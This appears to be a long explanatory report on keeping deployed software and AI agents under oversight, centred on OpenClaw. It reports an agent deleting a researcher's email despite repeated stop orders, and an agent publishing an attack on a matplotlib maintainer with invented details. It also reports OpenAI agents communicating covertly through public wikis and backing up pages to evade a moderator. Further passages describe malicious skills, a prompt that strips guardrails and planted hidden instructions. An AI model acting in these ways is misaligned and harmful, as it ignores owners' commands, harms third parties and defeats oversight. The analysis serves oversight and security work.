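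The security company Eye Security scanned more than 27,000 SharePoint servers between 18 and 23 July. Its *SharePoint Attacks* (2025) reports 396 compromised systems at 145 organisations in 41 countries, and 30 percent of the infections were in governments. The number of compromised systems kept rising after the emergency patches. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Shadowserver, which drew partly on Eye Security's data, confirmed more than 300 victims and counted over 10,700 servers still exposed. These totals are far smaller than those for Exchange, but the victims included the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

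That agency belongs to the Department of Energy. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that the attack had affected only a very small number of the department's systems, partly because the department mostly used Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft says that the flaws did not affect SharePoint Online. Practical 365's *ToolShell SharePoint Exploit* (2025) points out that Microsoft has not explained why. Microsoft may have repaired the online service before anyone attacked it, which would be a benefit of hosting, since a provider can change its own servers without waiting for thousands of customers to act. Or the online service may never have had the flaws because it runs different code, in which case the incident is weaker evidence about hosting in general. In either case, customers of the online service had nothing to install.

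CRN's *‘Patching Is Not Enough’ With Microsoft SharePoint Server Attacks* reports that many government agencies and companies still run SharePoint themselves because they have to, and that others may not realise they have a server. Organisations that don't know they have a server won't be reading Microsoft's security notices for it.

### When the hosted service fails

Hosted services have their own kind of failure. In 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which services use to identify users. With it they read the Exchange Online email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that reviewed major cyber incidents, found in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the key, combined with another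 flaw, could open essentially any Exchange Online account. Customers had nothing they could patch to prevent the intrusion, and the board concluded that Microsoft should have prevented it.

The State Department discovered the break-in in June 2023, which Microsoft had not noticed, because it had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

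Once the department had alerted Microsoft, the company could search its whole service and identify the other 21 organisations. No owner of an Exchange server in 2021 could have done that for anyone else. But Microsoft needed an alert from a customer with its own logs before it could start the search. The board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs by default at no extra charge.

### Updates that install themselves

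A default can help owners who never read a warning. In March 2021, Microsoft added its temporary Exchange fix to Defender Antivirus, so servers running Defender could receive the fix without the owner using the one-click tool. Microsoft's 92 percent figure combines patched servers with servers that had only a temporary fix, so it does not show how many owners Defender helped.

SharePoint also had a helpful default. Since September 2023, its updates have switched on a feature that passes incoming requests to the server's antivirus program for checking. Microsoft says this feature, correctly set up and used with Defender, stops attackers who have no login from exploiting the 2025 flaws. But because the default arrived in an update, it could not protect servers whose owners had stopped installing updates before then. Owners could also switch it off or run the server without a suitable antivirus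 program. Nobody has published how many of the 396 compromised systems had it working.

WordPress is free software that runs a large share of the world's websites. Since version 3.7, released in October 2013, it has installed its own minor and security updates unless the site's owner turns this off. It does this even if the owner has forgotten that the site exists, whereas many Exchange owners had to install updates themselves and failed to do so.

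The drawback of automatic updates is that they give the vendor back some central control. Anyone who runs the update system, or breaks into it, can change the software on every machine that accepts its updates. In 2020, Russian spies hid a back door in routine updates to SolarWinds' network management software, and thousands of customers installed it. Delaying those updates was safer than installing them promptly.

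Developers of agent harnesses such as OpenClaw also publish security patches for machines they do not control. Automatic updates would probably protect more owners than they harmed, since known flaws in old software are a constant danger and poisoned updates are rare. But some people run an agent themselves so that no company can change it overnight. They have a reason to turn automatic updates off, though they then have to follow security notices themselves.

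### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Exchange record is a good guide to flaws in a harness, which is ordinary software, but a poor guide to dangerous abilities in a model. A patch for Exchange closes a hole that no legitimate customer needs, whereas a model's ability to find holes in software is useful to defenders as well as attackers, so a developer cannot simply remove it as a defect. Releasing a more cautious version also does not change copies already downloaded.

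The owners' motives also differ, because a criminal who runs an agent wants to keep the old model, whereas the owner of a hacked Exchange server was a victim and wanted the same outcome as Microsoft and the FBI. Eight percent of Exchange owners were slow to patch, but presumably few wanted to keep the flaw.

Machines running agents would also be much harder to count. An Exchange server usually accepts connections from the internet, which is how RiskIQ and Shadowserver could find hundreds of thousands of them and how the FBI could reach the web shells. An agent on a laptop can work through outgoing connections alone, so an internet scan would miss it, and nobody could compile a table of model copies like the one of servers for March 2021.

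The FBI's legal argument would not easily apply to AI agents either, because it depended on hackers having damaged other people's computers. That could cover an agent that criminals had planted on a stranger's server, but an operator who installs a model on their own laptop has not damaged the laptop. Rule 41 also allows remote searches of computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means, which might fit an anonymous operator. Investigators would still need evidence of a crime and a way into the machine, such as the hackers' own web shells had provided on the Exchange servers.

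## OpenClaw: default settings, exposed machines and a failed stop command

The owner of an OpenClaw agent has to do much the same upkeep as the owner of an Exchange server. OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 as Clawdbot. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. Censys, a company that scans the internet to find out what software runs on it, reported in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of copies visible online rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week.

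A non-profit foundation now maintains OpenClaw, with support from several companies. One of them is OpenAI, where Steinberger leads a team.

### How the parts fit together

The main part of OpenClaw is the *gateway*, a program that runs continuously on the owner's computer. It receives messages, stores past sessions and runs the agent loop. The owner can message it through a browser page or a chat service such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack, so a request typed on a phone can start work on a computer at home.

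The tools can run commands, read and write files, and operate a web browser. The owner can also link other computers to the gateway so that the agent can run commands on them. *Skills* are downloadable packages of instructions and code for particular jobs, which the project distributes through a public marketplace called ClawHub. A skill can generally use any access the agent has, so a skill for sorting receipts could read the owner's tax records, and a malicious one could send them to a stranger.

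OpenClaw does not include a model. Its set-up program looks for an existing ChatGPT, Codex or Claude login, an API key (a code that gives software access to a provider's models), or a suitable model already on the computer, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. OpenClaw's "incognito" mode only keeps the normal transcript off the owner's disk, so the provider of a hosted model still receives every message.

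OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* suggests pairing a local model with a hosted model that checks commands before they run. The hosted model's provider then receives each command under review and some details of where it would run, but not the whole session.

### Gateways open to the internet

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. OpenClaw recommended an encrypted tunnel for remote access, but thousands of owners put the gateway directly on the public internet. Most of the gateways Censys found at the end of January required a secret token to see or use the agent, though a stranger could still find and attack the machines.

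Later counts were much higher. Bitsight's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* covers almost two weeks. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) cites a figure from the security company SecurityScorecard and adds its own search of Censys's data. Claw Times reports a third search, which Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran during a conference interview in March.

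| Date in 2026 | Exposed gateways | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Title of the gateway's browser page | Censys |
| 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Instances observed during the period | Bitsight |
| February | 135,000 | Technical features of the server's response | SecurityScorecard, cited by CyberDesserts |
| March | Almost 500,000 | Live search of Censys's data | Maor, cited by Claw Times |
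| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys's data, limited to machines that had just responded | CyberDesserts |

The counts differ partly because they were made in different ways. In January Censys searched for browser pages titled "clawdbot Control" or "Moltbot Control", so it would have missed any page that already carried the new name. It also could not detect gateways behind services such as Cloudflare Tunnel, which pass traffic along without exposing the machine. The two March figures are the hardest to reconcile, because both came from Censys's data and one is almost eight times the other. Claw Times gives no search terms for Maor's figure, which may include old records or other software.

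It is also unclear whether exposure fell. CyberDesserts concludes that it dropped by about 53 percent between February and the end of March, and thinks that press coverage and security warnings helped. But that figure compares scans by two different companies, SecurityScorecard and Censys. The two dated searches of Censys's data suggest that exposure nearly tripled between January and March, though the search terms changed in between. All five counts predate August, when OpenClaw changed its installer to refuse unprotected network set-ups, so they cannot be used to judge whether that change worked.

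A gateway that its owner closes to the internet drops out of these counts, but the agent keeps all its permissions. CyberDesserts points out that a company scanning its own network will not find an employee's gateway on a private cloud account, even if the agent there holds passwords to the company's systems.

### Exposed model servers

An owner can run a local model with Ollama, free software that loads an open-weight model and answers requests from other programs. By default, Ollama also accepts connections only from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days.

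That is a running total, not the number online at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found 10,600 in an earlier snapshot. NewMaxx (2026) cites a May 2026 estimate of roughly 300,000 from the security company Cyera.

Unlike an exposed OpenClaw gateway, an exposed Ollama server gives strangers access to a model rather than to the owner's mailbox and passwords. Ollama does not require a login, so anyone who finds the server can use the model while the owner pays for the electricity. A criminal could have it write thousands of fraudulent emails, and the model's developer would never see the requests. The owner could see them but may not know that the server is public. At least 201 of the servers used a standard prompt that removes the model's safety guardrails.

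Over 48 percent of the servers advertised tool calling. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk, because a stranger's prompt might set off actions in other systems. The figure probably overstates how many servers could set off such actions. The label means that the model can request a tool call, but a harness still has to carry it out, and Ollama's response does not show whether a harness is connected.

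SentinelLABS concludes that no central action could shut all these servers down. A cloud company can disable a machine it rents out, but over half the servers were on the networks of telecoms companies, which include home internet providers. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of up to 19 percent of the servers.

Security fixes reach them unevenly too. On 25 February 2026 Ollama fixed a flaw that let strangers read parts of the server's memory, including other people's conversations. NewMaxx reports that the release notes did not identify it as a security fix, so owners who read them had no reason to update quickly. Cyera did not make the flaw public until 5 May.

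Products meant to make agents safer can create the same vulnerability. NemoClaw, Nvidia's security layer for OpenClaw, set Ollama to accept connections from other machines. ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026) reports that a malicious web page could then plant lasting hidden instructions in the local model's set-up. Nvidia had fixed the Mac and Linux versions by late August, but not the Windows version.

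### Flaws in the gateway and malicious skills

Some attacks on OpenClaw could succeed even if the gateway was not exposed to the internet. In late January the security company DepthFirst discovered that a malicious website could go through an owner's browser to steal their token, then use it to take full control of the gateway. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, the attack needed only one click. OpenClaw fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-25253, in version 2026.1.29, shortly before it became public on 3 February.

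Another flaw mainly affected owners who had tried to be careful. Many had put a *reverse proxy*, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, in front of the gateway. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's handler for messages from BlueBubbles, a link to Apple's iMessage, trusted any request from the same machine without asking for the password. The proxy typically ran on that machine, so everything it passed on looked local, and a stranger who could reach the proxy could send the agent messages without the password. The corrected version no longer treats a local address as proof of identity. Cloudflare Tunnel was among the affected proxies, and owners who used it would not have appeared in Censys's January count.

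Skills gave attackers a third way in, through malware that owners installed themselves. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports that Koi Security examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. These skills looked legitimate but told the user to download or run something else first.

Popular skills were not necessarily safe. *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (Underhill, 2026) describes a skill called "What Would Elon Do?" that someone had promoted to the top of the public list. Researchers at Cisco found that it secretly sent data to an outside server.

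OpenClaw responded in February by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every skill on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), the system first compares the skill's digital fingerprint with those in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, a second tool analyses the whole package. ClawHub automatically approves skills that the tool rates as benign and flags suspicious ones.

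The scans reduce the risk but do not remove it. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more malicious skills, including two that installed data-stealing software on Macs. The scanners also raise many false alarms. OpenClaw closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation cases in one month of spring 2026, around 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. The project has since added scanners from Nvidia and Tencent.

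ClawHub is the part of OpenClaw that works most like a provider. Its moderators can block a malicious skill for everyone who downloads from the site. But they see only what people upload, not what agents do with it, and owners can install skills from elsewhere.

The developers have less control over the harness. Before version 2.0 came out in August 2026, OpenClaw had published 106 releases in 230 days, about one every two days. Between 10 January and 30 April it received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Claw Times notes that OpenClaw has no central kill switch and no way to patch every copy at once, so each owner must install updates.

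### Which defaults changed

OpenClaw has tightened its defaults on who can reach an agent much more than those on what the agent can do.

The August release stops an installation that would put the gateway on a network without authentication. OpenClaw's *Security*, a documentation page from October 2026, describes the other protections. On an ordinary installation, the gateway still accepts connections only from its own machine. The ready-made container images that people often use on servers still accept outside connections by default, and OpenClaw tells owners to add authentication to those. On most chat services, a stranger who messages the agent receives a pairing code and gets no further unless the owner approves. Group chats need the owner's permission too.

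The project also has an audit command that looks for common mistakes, such as an exposed gateway or overly loose command permissions. With an extra option, the command makes a deliberately limited set of repairs. It restricts open group chats, restores the hiding of sensitive data in logs and tightens file permissions. The command can only help owners who know to run it.

Commands, however, run without the owner's approval by default. In April 2026, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* called this "now the default host behavior", which suggests that the earlier default was stricter. When the developers introduced a safer mode about a month later, they wrote that they were "not changing the default today". In the November version of *Exec approvals*, the default still lets the agent run any command on the owner's machine without asking.

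Sandboxing is optional too, and TechSpot reports that version 2.0 left it off by default. The release added a separate sandbox for untrusted code, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) notes that it is also off by default.

OpenClaw's security page calls these defaults "conservative" and says owners who keep them are "in good shape". That is reasonable where strangers are concerned, but much less convincing when the danger is a hostile email the agent reads, a malicious skill, or the agent's own mistake, because all of these come through access the owner has already granted.

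Steinberger made a similar argument in response to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had disabled the guardrails, given the agents broad access to commands and used no sandbox, yet presented the results as what users get "out of the box". By April, however, broad access to commands without approval was the documented default, and sandboxing was optional. His stronger point is that OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per agent, and that anyone who shares an agent with strangers also shares its access.

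### Summer Yue's inbox

Later in February, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, lost control of an OpenClaw agent that was sorting her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes a screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, and it worked well. She then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. The real inbox was far larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Yue's instruction to wait got lost in that step.

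The agent began deleting mail. It posted its commands in the chat as it ran them, including one meant to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked from her phone what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed its processes.

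Through the chat, Yue could see each command and raise objections within minutes, but she could not stop the agent. Her messages may have waited in a queue while the agent worked, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Killing the processes worked in either case because an operating system can end a program regardless of what the model does. But Yue had to be near the machine to do it. If she had been on a train, the agent might have finished before she got home.

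A model provider would probably not have helped. If the agent used a hosted model, the provider could have ended the run by refusing the agent's next request. But clearing out old email looks like ordinary use, and only Yue knew she had told the agent to wait.

A task already under way can also continue to use permissions that the owner has withdrawn. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw in 2026 and found 24 flaws, none of them critical, which the developers fixed. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), one lesson was that a long-running agent's permissions need to be rechecked as it works, so that withdrawn access ends immediately.

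### Rules in the prompt and rules in the software

Yue's instruction was a sentence in the prompt, so it could work only if it stayed there and the model understood and followed it. A harness can enforce the same rule in code. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes a read-only session in which OpenClaw removes its tools for changing files and refuses to run commands. Compaction cannot remove this rule, because the rule is not part of the conversation.

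OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes five settings for commands. The harness can block every command, run only those on an approved list, ask the owner about any that aren't on the list, have a second model review the unlisted ones first, or run everything. If Yue's agent had been set to ask, it would have paused at the first command not on her list.

Yue's agent searched her mail with a command-line program and apparently used the same program to delete it. If that list of approved programs had contained just the program's name, the harness would have allowed both. OpenClaw also lets owners approve a program only with particular options, so a search could go ahead while a deletion needed permission, but an owner would have to know about this feature and write the rule correctly.

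A sandbox can keep an agent away from the files and programs on a computer, but Yue's email was on Google's servers, so a sandboxed agent with access to the mailbox could still have emptied it. Egress control would not have helped either, since the agent had a legitimate reason to connect to Google. A login that allowed the agent to read mail but not delete it would have protected her even if the harness had failed, because Google would have enforced the limit.

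### Approval requests that nobody reads

Owners get tired of being asked to approve every new command. An OpenClaw post describes approval prompts that arrive faster than anyone can read them. After a few minutes, it says, users turn on "YOLO mode", which runs commands without asking. The post gives no figures for how many users do this or how often they approve a command without reading it. The developers have an interest in this explanation, since their own default skips the prompts, but it fits the design of the software. An agent may run dozens of commands for one job, and most of them are harmless.

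Better approval prompts may help a little. OpenClaw now checks commands that contain other commands, so that a harmless-looking wrapper cannot hide a deletion. It can also highlight the programs involved. Since version 2026.8.1, pressing "always allow" approves only the same command in the same folder.

A bigger change would be to ask the owner less often. In the "auto" mode that OpenClaw introduced in spring 2026, commands on the owner's list run immediately, and a second model reviews the rest. At first the reviewer could approve only low-risk commands and passed everything else to the owner. By November it could also approve medium-risk commands and reject a command outright, giving a reason that the agent could use to find a safer approach. After three rejections in a row, the gateway asks the owner.

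The second model can also make mistakes, and it may lack information about what the owner wants. According to *Safer Than YOLO*, OpenClaw sends it the command, the folder the command would run in and some technical details. The list does not include the user's original request. The model could flag the deletion of hundreds of emails as risky, but it could not distinguish a user who had asked for an empty inbox from one who, like Yue, had said to wait. OpenClaw is experimenting with approvals that take the task into account.

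Anthropic lets Claude Code users write rules that forbid particular actions, and these rules apply even in the mode that skips approval requests. An owner who never wants an agent to empty a mailbox can forbid it once, before getting tired of prompts. These rules work best for a short list of obviously disastrous actions, because nobody can list every harmful command in advance.

Defaults matter most for owners who never write such rules. Shea-Blymyer, a researcher Fortune (2026) interviewed, doubts that most average users can fully understand OpenClaw's security problems, even though the developers document them. Version 2.0 probably made the defaults more important, because it moved much of the configuration out of the initial set-up so that people could start using an agent sooner. Most of those people will get an agent that runs commands without asking for approval.

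A stricter default would protect some of them but cause more interruptions, and the "auto" mode would probably be a better compromise than asking about everything. Any owner could still switch off the stricter setting with a single command. Someone tired of repeated prompts might do so, and an owner who wanted the agent to break into other people's computers would do so from the start.

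## The MJ Rathbun agent: an operator nobody could identify

When an OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, he didn't know whose agent it was or which computer it was running on. Summer Yue knew both when an agent was deleting her email that same month. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He reviews changes that strangers propose on GitHub, which hosts the project's code.

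### A closed proposal and an attack

Coding agents had been sending matplotlib many poor contributions, so the project required every change to involve a person who understood it. In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) judged the proposal clearly AI-generated and noticed crab and lobster emoji on the profile, a common sign of OpenClaw. Shambaugh had reserved the task for a new programmer to learn from, and he closed the proposal.

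The agent responded with a link to a post on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had searched his past contributions and the wider web for material. In the 1,100-word post, the agent accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but left the post online and kept proposing code to other projects.

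About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the case that included quotations he had never said, which its reporter had produced with AI. Ars withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Unlike with the false quotations, nobody knew who was responsible for the agent.

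### The operator's account

Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. He asked them to prove that they controlled the agent by sending him a unique key and posting the same key on one of the agent's accounts. Nobody did so for days. The agent's profile didn't help identify the owner, since a reader traced its picture to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialised in crustaceans and died in 1943.

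The operator eventually published an unsigned statement on the agent's blog, which at least showed that the writer could post there. Shambaugh reproduces much of it. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They had told the agent to find bugs, propose fixes, schedule its own work and blog often, so that they could read the blog instead of answering messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

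The operator denied having ordered the attack or read it before it went online. When the agent told them about the angry reaction, they wrote only that it "should act more professional". They left it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

The agent had its own accounts and ran in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the rest of the operator's files. Security advisers recommend this kind of separation, and it protected the operator's personal data. It didn't protect Shambaugh, because publishing to the web was part of the agent's job. The separation also removed links that might have connected the agent to its owner.

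### Several providers, each with part of the record

The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company saw all of the agent's activity. It is unclear whether they did this to avoid scrutiny or to try different models.

Switching might not have hidden the attack itself. If OpenClaw sent the session's history with each request, as Codex does, the provider whose model wrote the post also received the material about Shambaugh and probably the closed proposal. That provider could have blocked the request. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked on their websites. But a request to respond to a maintainer's unfair treatment might look harmless, especially in the middle of a long coding session.

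Switching between model providers makes a pattern of attacks harder to detect. If an agent attacked ten maintainers using five models from five providers, each provider might see only two quarrels and have no reason to connect them. An investigator would have to ask all five for records without knowing the account names. Closing one account would not stop the agent, because the harness could send its next request to another company. Providers could share information, but they would need a common clue, such as a payment card or a distinctive prompt, and a reason to look for it.

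### Who could have acted

| Party | What it could see | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Requests sent to their own models | Refuse a request or close an account | By the operator's account, one of their models wrote the attack |
| GitHub | The account's sign-up details and its activity on the site | Suspend the account and remove its posts | The account stayed active for days after the attack |
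| OpenClaw project | Nothing the agent did privately | Change the software and default instructions for future users | It had no means of stopping this agent |
| Operator | Everything on the virtual machine | Correct the agent or shut it down | Sent one mild correction and left it running |
| Shambaugh | The agent's public posts and code | Close the proposal, reply publicly and ask others to act | Did all three |

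The operator had the most information about the agent and the most control over it, but made little use of them. Of the other parties, GitHub was in the best position to act, because the agent posted its code, comments and blog through GitHub's command-line tool and one suspension could have interrupted all three. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then stopped posting. The operator probably ended the activity, since the agent had just published a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out".

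The OpenClaw project cannot see or stop its users' agents, but it wrote the default version of SOUL.md, the file that sets an agent's personality. The default instructions are for the agent to have opinions, be resourceful before asking, and update the file as it learns who it is.

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible. They rely on a standard definition of accountability, in which someone must explain their conduct, others can question and judge it, and the person may face consequences. They list twenty conditions that undermine accountability and, using OpenClaw's documentation, Shambaugh's report and a security analysis, found seventeen of them in OpenClaw. In the Rathbun case, the agent was the only actor anyone could identify, and it cannot be punished.

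The count of seventeen does not measure how serious each condition is. The operator later provided an explanation, but did so on their own terms and faced no known consequences. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. GitHub could, for example, require a reachable owner for every agent account.

### How much the agent did alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or review, a 20 percent chance that an operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are personal estimates, but he sets out the evidence for each.

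A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this pattern good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

The agent's continuous activity is good evidence that software was doing the work, since a person would have needed sleep. It is weaker evidence of whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent a single instruction at any time. Bollinger and colleagues generally rate continuous activity as a weak sign of an autonomous agent, because it is easy to fake.

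Other details support Shambaugh's view. The agent published long posts back to back, with more research than a person could have done by hand in the time. The posts are polished and use straight apostrophes, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and the curly apostrophes of a word processor. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to stir up trouble. But an operator could have suggested the attack and left the research and writing to the agent.

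Several observers were more cautious than Shambaugh. 404 Media refers to an "alleged AI agent" in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* and notes that people had posed as agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The AI Incident Database also uses "allegedly" in its entry for *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). A reader commenting on Schneier's post *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt.

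The prompt, the session transcripts and earlier versions of SOUL.md would help to settle the matter. The operator controlled the machine that would have held these records and had a reason to play down their own part. The operator published what they said was the agent's SOUL.md. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to back down and to champion free speech. It contains no order to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

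The operator said they did not know when the lines about backing down and free speech were added to the file or changed. The agent could edit the file, so it may have written some of its own standing instructions without the operator noticing. The file included an instruction to report any change to the operator, but this was only part of the prompt, and the agent could have failed to follow it.

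Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation matters little, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether a person or an agent starts it. That is true for the victim, but the explanation matters for oversight. A careless operator might have accepted a harness that held each blog post for approval, while an operator who wanted the attack would have approved the post. Even a careless operator might have switched approvals off, given how often this one told the agent not to ask.

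### Searching public traces

Shambaugh and Lehmann investigated the agent using only public records. Bollinger and colleagues suggest doing this routinely. They rate activity in public code repositories as easy to monitor and moderately useful, and it is one of the few traces they expect a coding agent to leave if it runs entirely on its owner's machine.

Rathbun was unusually easy to study because it worked in public and kept a blog. Its records showed what it did and when, but did not identify its owner. Shambaugh tried to analyse its activity by time of day, but the agent was often responding to other people, so the pattern mostly reflected when American users were online. He found some clues to the operator's location and background but chose not to publish them.

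Public reports can also show how common such incidents are. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared online between October 2025 and March 2026. Bollinger and colleagues report that the centre found 698 credible incidents of scheming-related behaviour, including an agent's hostile post about a developer who had rejected its code. This method depends on someone publishing a record, but the operator of a local agent can keep every transcript private, and victims may not realise that an agent was involved.

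Outsiders have also discovered misbehaving agents that belonged to a large company. In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents working on web research tasks used a dormant German wiki to share answers. Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that a moderator noticed and began cleaning up on 2 June. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

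The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, but returned briefly in July. Researchers published the case in September. Within days, six groups of investigators had found traces on more than ten other sites, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

The wiki's moderator could delete pages but could not stop the agents from making more, while OpenAI could shut the agents down. If the agents had been running on a private machine with a local model, the moderator would have had to rely on blocking edits or taking the wiki offline.

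Public evidence also has gaps that a provider's records could fill. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours using public data to reconstruct OpenAI agents' activity against the Australian government and other organisations. They found that the agents had reached some test versions of websites. But some records had been erased or were inaccessible, so they could not rule out from public data that the agents had accessed sensitive information.

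Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable trace now available is network traffic to the companies that run advanced models, but an agent with a local model produces no such traffic.

### Identifiers and registered owners

Shambaugh wants rules that require AI agents to be identified and their owners to be traceable, and that make platforms enforce both requirements. He also wants operators to be legally liable for what their agents do.

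An identifier could be a label on an account or a code that an agent presents to each service, as *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes. A label that only identified the agent as an AI would have added little here, because Shambaugh already knew that and needed a way to reach a person who could stop the agent.

Moltbook shows how weak the link between an agent and its owner can be. Shambaugh notes that joining required only an unverified account on X. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's agents, an average of 88 each, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). A researcher showed that one agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts, because the site did not limit how fast anyone could create them. A useful register would have to check that each owner was a real, reachable person and limit how many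 agents they could add.

Even a carefully kept register would miss an operator who refused to use it. That operator could run a local model, remove any code that identified the agent and open an account in an invented person's name. The agent's proposals would then look like anyone else's. A service could turn away every visitor without a verified identity, but that would also exclude many people.

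### Platforms as overseers

GitHub can suspend an agent's account wherever the model runs. A platform can also limit how many proposals a new account makes, compare accounts that behave alike, and act on complaints. It could pause an agent's account if the owner doesn't answer a complaint within a day. Rathbun's operator was reading the agent's reports, so a message from GitHub might have reached them well before the six days ended.

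Platforms can also make mistakes. *A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) reports on a man who says Meta closed his accounts because it detected his AI agent. He says the agent then set up emails to members of Congress and filed a lawsuit against Meta. He may be wrong about why Meta closed his accounts, but a platform that polices agents would need an appeals process, because some users rely on their agents for legitimate work and a person may write or click in ways that resemble an agent.

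A suspension also applies only on the platform that issues it. An uncooperative operator can open another account or move the blog to a rented server. Each company that hosts the agent's work can remove what it hosts, but none can switch off the operator's computer, so the agent keeps running. Small sites have fewer staff and tools than GitHub, as the wiki's lone clean-up effort showed.

### The privacy objection

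A register of agent owners would name many people who had done nothing wrong. A leak could expose them to harassment, and a government could use the list to find critics who publish through agents. Harassment is easy to imagine in the Rathbun case, where thousands of strangers were angry with the operator. Shambaugh withheld the clues he had found because he did not think a witch hunt would help.

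Supporters of registration can reply that an owner could be traceable without being public. The register could display only a number and release the name under a court order, much as a car's number plate does not show the driver's address. Many complaints would not require a name. Shambaugh asked for proof of control over the agent and a way to talk, and allowed the operator to stay anonymous.

This addresses the worry about public exposure better than the worry about governments, because a court could still order whoever holds the list to release it. A platform could reduce the risk by storing only a working contact address for most agents and asking for a verified name for those that handle money or sensitive data.

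Neither the lighter rule nor a full register would catch an operator determined to hide. But the lighter rule could reach people like Rathbun's operator, if their account is true. They carelessly let an agent publish whatever it wrote, but they read its messages and eventually responded to the person it had harmed.

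## GLM-5.3: safeguards trained into downloadable weights

Nobody could find the operator of the MJ Rathbun agent, but that would have mattered much less if the model behind it had refused to write the attack on Scott Shambaugh. Developers train most open-weight models to refuse some harmful requests, and those refusals work on any machine, without a company monitoring it. But an operator who has the weights can also change them. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic measured how easily someone could get past the refusals of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released the month before.

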